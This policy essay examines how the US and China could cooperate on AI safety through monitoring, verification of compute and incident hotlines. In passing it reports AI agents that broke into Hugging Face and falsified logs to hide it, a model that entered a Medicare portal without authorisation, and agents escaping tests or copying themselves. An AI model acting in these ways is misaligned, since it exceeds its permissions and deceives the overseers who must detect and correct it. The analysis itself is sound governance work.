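Sheehan argues that even if both sides would act anyway, talks can make each better at what it is already trying to do. Americans have done technical research on the safety of the most advanced models for longer, while Chinese regulators have required registration and testing for several years. The two could compare methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operators. Learning to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build it, so Sheehan would share techniques that improve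 safety much more than capability. A method that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

Talks can also correct the assumption that the other side is doing nothing. Sheehan calls trust between the United States and China "both unrealistic and unnecessary", and wants American officials to judge how well their Chinese counterparts understand a risk instead of taking their word that they are dealing with it. An official who can explain in detail how a test works and where it fails has probably worked on it, or has colleagues who have. Such an explanation is decent evidence that the official's government has competent people, but poor evidence of its policy, and Sheehan accepts that understanding does not guarantee action. Either government could send excellent scientists to a meeting and ignore their advice at home.

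Taking a safety measure and telling the rival about it are also separate decisions. A government may gain by testing its models whatever its rival does, but lose by revealing what the tests found. Revealing the results has its own threshold of trust, which may be well above zero.

Parallel action stops working when caution would make a country lose its place in the race. A short safety test may still be worthwhile, but a six-month delay might not be if the rival used those months to move ahead. In Gan's model, the leading country can pause for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. But some domestic rules that the leader adopted alone, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, lowered its own risk of catastrophe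 in the model while raising the risk for the world. They slowed the leader late in the race and let a less careful follower catch up when systems were already highly capable.

Advocates of parallel action differ over what should come later. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and limits on model releases until gradual confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust". They would therefore require trust for commitments that restrict what each country may build, but not for exchanges of technical practice.

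### Monitoring in place of trust

A government with much to lose if a rival cheats can ask to check the rival's compliance itself. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that with enough monitoring "there is no need for trust", because the monitoring state will catch any cheating at once and respond. They argue that rivals seldom agree to such monitoring, despite the high cost of arms races, because inspectors who can see whether a state is complying can usually see other things too, some of which would help an enemy attack it.

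In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let D be what the agreement is worth to the two sides together compared with having none, M the military benefit of success, k the cost of trying, and δ the weight on the next period. An agreement can deter secret arming if

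δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]D ≥ δλM − k.

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If λ = 0.1, D = 10, k = 1 and M = 50, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the monitor has to detect at least a third of secret efforts in each period. If M rises to 80, it has to detect at least two-thirds. The faster a secret programme could succeed, and the more it would change the balance of power, the closer the monitoring has to be.

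The monitored state's safety sets an upper limit on τ. If inspectors learn too much about its bases or factories, the monitoring state may gain more from attacking, or from arming to exploit the weaknesses it has found, than from keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the monitored state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They show that without this trade-off, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would know immediately if its rival began to arm, and would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

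Gan reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about speed because he counts what governments spend on monitoring, while Coe and Vaynman treat that spending as negligible. But Gan leaves out the risk that monitoring exposes secrets. A real agreement to limit AI would face both problems.

Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, shows that a state can resist inspection because it has secrets other than the one the inspectors are looking for. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but he continued to obstruct inspectors. The places they most needed to see included his palaces and the offices of the security service that protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States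 invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the naval powers were able to limit their large warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it under construction. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, whose men and machines were hard to tell from civilian ones. Inspectors could have told the difference, but Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

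In two Cold War cases, the same rivals reached agreement after the monitoring changed. Talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreements in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty instead included a sensor at a missile factory to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

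The stakes were high, as the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over two centuries. But this figure doesn't measure how many agreements the trade-off prevented, because domestic politics and a wish for superiority also discouraged agreement. The paired Cold War cases are better evidence of the trade-off's effect, though Soviet politics had also changed considerably by 1987.

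Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilian. AI partly resembles both. A big data centre is hard to hide, but an inspector outside cannot tell whether it is training a weapons system or answering customers' questions. To find out, the inspector has to get close to the models and code that the owner most wants to protect.

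### What can governments check now?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* which AI agreements two governments that distrust each other could verify now, and which they could verify after five years of serious work. They deliberately assume that technical progress will make verification harder and that the AI systems involved will hold state secrets.

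| Agreement | Checkable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
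| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits mean that the sender has to accept the risk of misuse. For safety talks, it is encouraging that a government can share what it knows about a threat (first row), but discouraging that it cannot yet verify that its rival has a working system for catching dangerous computations (fourth row). Weapons are hard to verify because many of the devices are mobile and armies will not let an enemy inspect them. Detailed rules to enforce what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about human control would face this difficulty.

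Checks from outside a data centre work best on large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can usually spot a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A government could also hide a larger site if it tried, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

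Records of who owns advanced AI chips help to detect hidden clusters, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Better records would not end the problem, because as software improves, developers can do more with fewer chips.

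A government that admits inspectors can join them in monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Scher and Thiergart's 2025 survey of verification mechanisms rates this as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. Like the sensor at the missile factory, this monitoring reveals little about what goes on inside. Inspectors can confirm that nobody has removed the chips, but not what the chips are computing.

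Checking the computation itself without exposing it is harder. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. The participants inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation and learned the result without seeing each other's data. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that shields data while the chip processes it. Harack thinks it is good enough for commercial models today, but its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides would guard. Each country's chips would produce a coded fingerprint of their work as they ran, and the neutral centre would later use it to confirm that the country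 had handed over the genuine records.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify six kinds of check that could each work largely independently. One uses security features inside the chips, another intercepts the data that passes between them, and a third measures physical signs of activity, such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These human checks need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical checks until researchers have made substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also observes that proposals for an AI treaty depend on devices, such as meters built into chips, that are not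 yet good enough to use for governance.

A government could now get some assurance that its rival had not secretly built a giant new data centre, but not comparable assurance that the operators of a known data centre were following a rule about what they trained. Governments can exchange warnings without either kind of assurance. If China tells the United States that a criminal group is using a particular security flaw to enter hospital networks, American engineers can look for the flaw themselves.

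### Trust in the monitors

Critics point out that verification doesn't replace trust, because somebody has to trust the verification. Coe and Vaynman accept this for inspectors from a third country or an international body. Such inspectors would avoid the trade-off if they reported only whether a state was complying, but each side would have to believe that they will report violations honestly and that the other side's spies have not joined the team. Iraq had good reason to suspect that spies had joined the teams inspecting it.

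The same doubt applies to machines. A Chinese official might not believe a compliance report from a chip designed in California, and an American official might doubt one from Shenzhen. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for checks built into chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate gateway device that would record the traffic in and out of a group of AI chips for later examination, so that neither government would have to trust the chips. However, both would have to trust the gateway. The design is also only schematic, and it covers only the computers that a country has declared.

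This objection is correct, but it doesn't show that states must trust each other before they can cooperate. A government that relies on a gateway device needs to believe that the device works, which its engineers can test by taking copies apart. They have no comparable test for Xi's or Trump's intentions. Using several checks also reduces the reliance on any one of them. If three independent checks each miss 30 per cent of violations, all three together miss fewer than 3 per cent. This calculation fails if the checks share a weakness, such as a corrupted supplier or a well-placed spy who might defeat all three at once.

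It is harder to do without some trust in the rival itself. A state that lets monitors in has to trust the other government not to use what they learn to attack it, and not to treat every ambiguous finding as an excuse to withdraw. In most of Cook, Hardin and Levi's examples, people can appeal to some authority when a supervisor abuses their position. If China or the United States misused an inspection, the other would have no such authority to appeal to.

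Warnings pose a milder form of the problem. Cryptography can confirm that a message came from the right office in Beijing or Washington, but not that its contents are true. When a warning is urgent and only the other state has the evidence, officials have to decide whether to act before checking it. They will be more willing to act if earlier warnings from the same office proved accurate.

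## Which AI safety subjects can be discussed without military ones?

Safety talks between rival states could cover a warning that a gang is attacking hospitals or a joint study of how to test models for dangerous skills, but the study would reveal much more to a rival about a country's AI systems. Governments that want to leave military AI for later need a way to choose subjects they can discuss without it.

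Three tests help identify AI safety subjects that rival states can discuss without discussing military ones. A subject passes the shared-harm test if the harm it concerns would hurt both states and neither would gain by letting it happen to the other. It passes the disclosure test if the two sides can discuss it without revealing much about what their AI systems can do. It passes the transfer test if the knowledge they share does not strengthen either state against the other.

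*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses versions of the disclosure and transfer tests to pick subjects for unofficial US–China talks. The paper gives several reasons a government might fear disclosure. A rival that learns how good a country's cyber defences are can invest in other kinds of attack, and one that learns that the AI running a power grid is fragile can target that system. Even the choice of subject can reveal information. If American experts keep returning to AI-designed pathogens, their Chinese counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American laboratories have seen a model get better at designing them.

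The transfer test matters because many safety techniques also make AI more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also better at following instructions, including a military's.

### Shared worries and safe cooperation

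Two governments can worry about the same thing and still be unable to work on it together safely. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared worries in 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards and company papers. Researchers fluent in both languages picked out 430 passages, sorted them by the risk or type of regulation they discussed, and graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

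The overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on systems that tell users too little about how they work. It was at least moderate on every other risk except privacy, and moderate on abilities that threaten national security, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for these abilities and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. They recommend separate talks on technical standards, limited to the safety of commercial products.

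The American side of this comparison is out of date because it relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar intentions. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that the subjects with the most common ground may not be the ones where talks would do the most good.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges four areas of research against four risks of cooperation. Joint work might advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

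Bucknall and colleagues concluded that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification research and shared protocols than on evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves) or shared infrastructure such as computing clusters. Verification often means confirming a claim that both sides already know, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, so it need not reveal anything new. Protocols mostly write down existing knowledge. However, a partner that helps design a verification device could build in a way to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. Shared protocols also carry a risk, because governments and companies use standards bodies to favour their own products.

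The two studies seem to disagree about evaluations because they applied different tests. Siddiqui and colleagues, who in effect applied the shared-harm test, recommend evaluations for government talks. Bucknall and colleagues, who mostly applied the disclosure and transfer tests, put evaluations among the harder areas, but they do not want governments to avoid them altogether. Some kinds of evaluation are much safer to share than others.

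Applied to six subjects that the two governments might discuss, the tests give mixed results.

| Subject | Do both states lose from the harm? | Can they discuss it without revealing capabilities? | Can they share knowledge without strengthening the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist use of models for biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes, except for the tests themselves |
| Cybercrime | Partly | Only in general terms | Mainly for flaws that engineers have already fixed |
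| Incident reporting | Mostly | Yes for the rules, less so for the reports | Mostly |
| Evaluation methods | Yes | Partly | Only for some abilities |
| Alignment research | Yes | Yes, if already published | Only for some techniques |
| Security of openly released models | Partly | Yes | Mostly |

### Terrorism and cybercrime

Terrorist use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons is the clearest case of a harm that both countries would share. An epidemic could spread to both countries wherever it began, and neither could count on its rival suffering more.

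The two governments have not always described this danger the same way. Biden's order focused on how much an AI system adds to what a would-be weapon-maker can already find on the internet, while Chinese institutions tended to treat the subject as one of forbidden content. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, tested models on hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to discuss poisons might do well on such a test and still help a persistent user through a series of harmless-looking steps. A Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference.

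Comparing tests would help to close this gap, but it would also reveal knowledge useful for making weapons. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need questions that would matter to a weapon-maker, along with the right answers. The best questions concern the steps at which amateurs usually fail, and the answers explain how to get past them. Sharing such a test therefore reveals some of the knowledge that the model's safeguards exist to protect. Bucknall and colleagues add that a state that wants a dangerous model could use a scored test to measure its progress. American and Chinese government scientists probably know much of this material already, so a leak from the talks to a terrorist group may be the worse outcome.

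Governments can avoid most of this risk by discussing everything except the test questions and answers. They can tell each other which kinds of ability they test for, what result would make them hold back a model, and which groups have tried to misuse a model. They may eventually be able to do more, since researchers have shown in early trials that one party can run another's test on a model without seeing the test data.

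Cybercrime is harder to separate from security. Gangs that lock hospital records for ransom hurt both countries, but both governments also break into foreign networks, and their intelligence services want the same skills and software flaws that the gangs use. A Chinese technical standard warns that AI may write malware, and Biden's order raised a similar concern. But Siddiqui and colleagues also found an American order on foreign investment that treats the cyber abilities of "countries of concern" as a threat in themselves. Two governments that wanted to estimate how much damage AI-assisted criminals could do to their networks would have to explain how those networks work, which an attacker would want to know.

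Repairing open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, is the part of the subject easiest to separate from military matters. Companies in both countries build on much of the same code, so a repair protects both. American and Chinese documents also show strong agreement that AI can help with cyber defence. Biden ordered two government departments to try using AI to find and fix software flaws, and the Chinese company Tencent described using it to predict attacks.

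Even sharing software flaws carries a risk, because an intelligence service that knows about a flaw can use it to break in until most users have installed a fix. Governments could reduce this risk by reporting the flaw directly to the engineers who maintain the software and telling each other only after the fix is available. But that would leave the governments with less to do, and the rival's spies could still break into the systems of users who were slow to update.

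### Incident reports and other procedures

Officials can agree on what counts as an AI incident without describing their own systems, so rules for reporting incidents easily pass the disclosure and transfer tests. Bucknall and colleagues recommend work on a common definition because public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and miss what companies keep private. The two sides would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a report, what the report should include and who receives it.

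The reports reveal more than the rules do. If an American company reports that its AI agent escaped from a test by exploiting a flaw nobody had noticed, Chinese officials learn that the company has an agent able to find such flaws. They learn less if the report covers only what the agent attacked, when, and how to block the attack. Such a report may be enough for the victim to defend itself, but it will not help Chinese laboratories avoid the same mistake.

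*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, recommends incident reporting and risk-management protocols as safer subjects than technical help. RAND accepts that the United States has an interest in safer Chinese systems, but compares some technical help to giving a reckless driver better brakes. A military that finds its AI easier to control may use it in more weapons, and the AI may still be unreliable enough to cause a crisis. American officials had a similar fear when they decided not to share safety devices for nuclear weapons with Pakistan.

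Discussing procedures could have this effect too, as RAND acknowledges, but it would at least avoid leaking the most sensitive technical details. Washington might also learn from China. When RAND published its advice in January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

One objection to RAND's caution is that China's researchers are good enough to discover most American safety techniques themselves. RAND replies that a technical lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This reply is convincing for an unpublished technique that also makes models more capable, but much less so for a method that American researchers are about to publish.

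Discussing procedures can also leak information. Guest and Williams note that if a company says it has started testing its models for a particular dangerous skill, listeners may infer that its newest model has that skill. If a company suddenly takes more precautions, they may infer that its systems have suddenly become more capable. Talks about what every developer should do carry less of this risk than talks about what a named company has just done.

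### Evaluation methods and alignment research

The same method can both test a model and improve it. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they look for prompts or extra training that bring out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some of their products. A government that shares its methods for bringing out a model's hacking skills may therefore help its rival build models that are better at hacking.

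Guest and Williams therefore distinguish between offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, and evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control. They think rivals can more safely share methods for testing evasive abilities, because it is hard to see how a state could use a model that escapes human control as a weapon against another. By this reasoning, Sheehan's proposal that rivals compare tests for evading operators is reasonable, but extending it to tests for pathogen design goes too far.

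The distinction looked firmer in 2024 than it does now. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 falsified logs to hide their activity, a skill also useful in a deliberate cyberattack. A method that reliably brings out this behaviour in a test might therefore help a state build a better cyber weapon. Guest and Williams anticipated part of the problem, noting that work on whether AI systems can copy themselves might help anyone trying to build more capable agents. They also warned that some testing methods make sense only for models above a certain capability level, so a government that shares one reveals that it has such a model.

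Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk, but they do not address the harms that led the two governments to start talks. Shared software for running tests may be a better compromise. The UK's AI Security Institute and a Singaporean foundation have each published such software, and a government can use it to run its own secret questions. The two sides could then agree on how to conduct and report a test without exchanging its contents.

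Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has a similar problem with transfer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came out of this field. RAND also cites research into what happens inside a model as it works. This research largely aims to find out whether a system is safe, but a few of its discoveries have inspired more efficient designs that are no safer. These designs are especially useful to developers with fewer advanced chips, such as Chinese companies subject to American export controls.

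Some alignment research carries a smaller risk. Guest and Williams suggest work on detecting abnormal behavior in AI systems, discouraging systems from seeking power, and preventing accidents when several systems interact. Simple trading programs caused such an accident in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. If American and Chinese agents trade or negotiate with each other, neither country can prevent these accidents by studying only its own agents. Explaining how a safeguard fits a particular system could still reveal something about that system.

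Safeguards against misuse raise a political problem as well. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb could also stop it from criticising the government. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so an American company that helps a Chinese one build better filters may be helping it censor.

Published research avoids most of these difficulties because the rival can already read it, so official talks about it would transfer little new information. Some of it is already written jointly. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Official talks could still help by showing each government which results the other takes seriously, but experts could not discuss what they had seen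 in unreleased systems, which is often the most important evidence.

### Openly released models

A company that releases an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and cannot take them back. American and Chinese experts can both download such a model and test how easily a criminal could remove its safeguards, so they can compare results without revealing much about their secret systems. They would still have to keep criminals from learning how to remove the safeguards.

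The two countries would find it harder to agree on whether companies should release open-weight models at all. Terrorists could use an open model against either country, but restrictions would do more harm to the country whose companies relied more on open release. The critics of Beijing whose views Kimmel summarises already complain about the spread of Chinese open-weight models. Chinese companies and officials have defended wide access. Zhipu argued in a paper on one of its models that including more people in the technology was a better defence against harm than restricting access. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 statement of principles, holds that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. A proposal to limit releases could therefore look like an attempt to stop Chinese companies from competing.

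Officials could begin by discussing the facts about AI dangers and leave restrictions aside. Kimmel suggests asking companies and researchers what early signs of danger they see in the latest open-weight models. Two teams that test the same public model can check each other's results, which they cannot do with a model that only one of them has. If they agree that a model gives real help to weapon-makers, their governments still have to decide how to respond, and the commercial rivalry affects that decision.

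### What former negotiators think is feasible

Kimmel's poll, published in September 2026, suggests that military subjects are not always harder than non-military ones. The former US officials polled, who had negotiated with China, gave only two subjects a better than even chance. One, the repair of open-source software, is a safety subject, and the other, nuclear risk, is a security subject.

Officials may have rated nuclear risk as feasible because the two governments had already reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons in 2024, while most of the safety subjects had no record of successful talks. Kimmel also defined feasibility broadly, as the chance, scored from 1 to 5, that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress despite the many ways in which US–China talks fail. Those failures include suspensions over unrelated quarrels, which can stop talks even on a subject that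 passes all three tests.

When Kimmel combined these scores with those for value, the leading topics were AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk. All but the last are mainly about misuse. Kimmel says these topics scored high because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align, which is close to the shared-harm test. Kimmel would have a working group on them start with exchanges of information that require little of either government, then move on to closer cooperation.

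A poll of so few people, recruited through personal contacts and referrals, can't support fine distinctions between topics. If one official changed a rating by two points, the officials' average would move by about 0.3. All the officials were American, so their ratings don't show what Chinese negotiators would consider feasible.

### The dual-use objection

Critics can object that nobody can separate civilian from military AI, so talks about one are always partly about the other. The best evidence for this view comes from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of why some military technologies were easier to limit by agreement than others. It covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, from early firearms to drones.

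Results depended on the combination of two features. The first is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, a state needs close inspection to catch cheating. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wider use worsens the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described.

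| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with few obstacles | Warships: agreements that relied on spying instead of inspections |
| **Military and civilian versions hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with close inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and later space technology: almost no agreements |

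Long-range missiles are an example of how a technology can move between these groups. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the SALT I agreements of 1972 possible. Vaynman and Volpe add that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same rockets from similar sites. By the early 1970s, its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres, while its missiles were kept in underground silos.

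Civilian and military uses of space technology, by contrast, were hard to separate. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators asked the United States to count its civilian Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. Three attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

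Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the technologies in what they call the "dead zone", where states reach almost no agreements. Military and civilian systems may differ only in code that outsiders cannot see, and both armed forces and companies will use AI for nearly everything. This is a forecast, since AI was not among the technologies they studied, and they do not claim that technology alone decides whether states reach an agreement. Still, their reasoning is a serious problem for any plan to limit military AI. It may also seem bad for safety talks, because two leading fears about misuse concern modern biotechnology and cyber weapons, which are already in the dead zone.

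Rival states can discuss misuse by non-state actors without limiting their own weapons. Vaynman and Volpe explain why states struggle with such limits. The United States and China could each keep every military AI system they have and still tell each other that someone has tried to design a pathogen. Because neither has promised to give anything up, neither needs inspectors to check whether the other is cheating, and each decides for itself how much to reveal. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments faced with technologies like AI should try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities. The disadvantage of managing behaviour is that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done, whereas a warning about terrorists may arrive in time to prevent an attack.

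Discussion of any of these subjects can still touch on military matters. The model that a terrorist tries to misuse may be the same one that an army uses to plan operations, so a detailed account of what the terrorist got out of it would also reveal what the army has. A warning about a criminal gang becomes a security matter if the gang turns out to work for the other government.

The answer also no longer holds if the talks move from warnings to restrictions. Suppose the two governments agreed to bar companies from releasing models that can find unknown software flaws, to keep a powerful hacking tool from criminals. Each would want to know whether the other was enforcing the ban and whether the other's armed forces were still using the withheld models.

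## How would rivals notify each other of AI misuse and accidents?

During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The entry reportedly took place on 18 June, and OpenAI reportedly learned of it in August and reported it on 10 September. The exact dates are less certain because EconoTimes gives only the month of the entry. If they are right, 84 days passed between the entry and the report.

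Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an American attack. If the model had entered a Chinese health portal instead, officials in Beijing would have had to consider whether the United States was attacking. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is meant for such cases, but EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what a government should do after an alert. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the Shenzhen summit in November, again without details.

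For a warning to work, a company has to notice the incident and tell its own government. An agency then has to decide that the rival should know, and its message has to reach someone who believes it and can act on it.

### From the company to its own government

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 of the 84 days of the Medicare delay to learn what its model had done, depending on when in August it found out. An agreement between governments could not have shortened that period directly, because a government cannot report an incident that its companies have not noticed.

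The victim of an AI incident may notice it before the country it came from does. Chinese engineers who found an intruder in a health portal might trace it to a rented American server without learning whether a spy, a criminal or a runaway test was behind it. A channel that carried questions as well as warnings would help them. The United States and Russia agreed on something similar in 2013, allowing each side to ask about hacking that seemed to come from the other's territory. If Beijing supplied a date and a network address, American laboratories could search their logs for matches, which is much easier than looking for an unknown incident. But asking takes some trust, because if an American intelligence agency were behind the intrusion, it would learn from the question that China had spotted it.

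A company that learns of an incident needs a reason to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country has only part of such a system.

The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. In *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that government reviews of new models were voluntary, though the administration reserved the right to intervene if a laboratory pressed on despite safety concerns. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or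 serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition centres on deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers to get round controls. A model that opened some non-public statistical files would probably not qualify. The report also goes to a state office with no role in foreign policy, although that office may pass it to the federal government.

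China has more reporting rules, as RAND pointed out, but it wrote them mainly for other problems. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Chinese cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 set much tighter deadlines, giving most network operators four hours to report a serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These rules deal mainly with damage to the operator's own networks and data, so it is unclear whether they cover a Chinese company whose agent breaks into a foreign hospital.

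Neither country clearly requires developers to report when an AI system does harm abroad, which is the event that matters most for a channel between the two governments. Each country could close this gap with a domestic law, without trusting the other. Companies might resist, because a report to their own government could reach a foreign government and then a foreign court.

### Which incidents should a government pass on?

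Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, notes that the public AI Incident Database has thousands of entries (Ruhl (2024), *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). If governments notified each other of every such event, officials would soon stop reading the notices. Governments need a threshold for reporting, and the Medicare case would meet some of those proposed so far but not others.

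Bessent's proposal covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Medicare entry would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. It would meet Bessent's only if an official decided that a health statistics portal was a matter of national security.

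Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply because an agency only needs to establish that the agent entered a system without permission, which it can do before anyone has measured the damage or found the cause. But agents may soon break into websites so often that the channel fills with trivial cases. To prevent this, the governments could list protected targets, such as hospitals, power grids, banks and government networks, and report any unauthorised entry into those. For other targets, they could wait for evidence of serious harm before reporting.

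Some dangerous errors would fall outside all of these rules. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared in the spring of 2026 to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine secret and public information, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review revealed the mistake. Nobody entered a network or suffered any harm, yet one of CNN's sources said the error "almost started a war". China would have liked to know, but the United States would have had to reveal its surveillance of the ship and its plan to board it, and states are unlikely to make such admissions through a safety channel.

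Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a broader proposal, under which each side would report rogue AI systems anywhere in the world and any actions by its own autonomous systems that the other might mistake for an attack. The risk of misreading is a good reason to warn a rival, but it is a poor threshold for reporting on its own, because the sender has to guess how the receiver will interpret an event, and a government that distrusts its rival may guess badly.

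Misuse needs a different reporting threshold from accidents, because a warning about terrorists is most useful before they have done any harm. For example, a company might block an account after repeated requests for help with a toxin and find signs that the user is in the other country. Governments could report such an attempt when the user has persisted after refusals and appears able to carry out the plan. Police may still want to delay the warning to avoid alerting suspects to an investigation.

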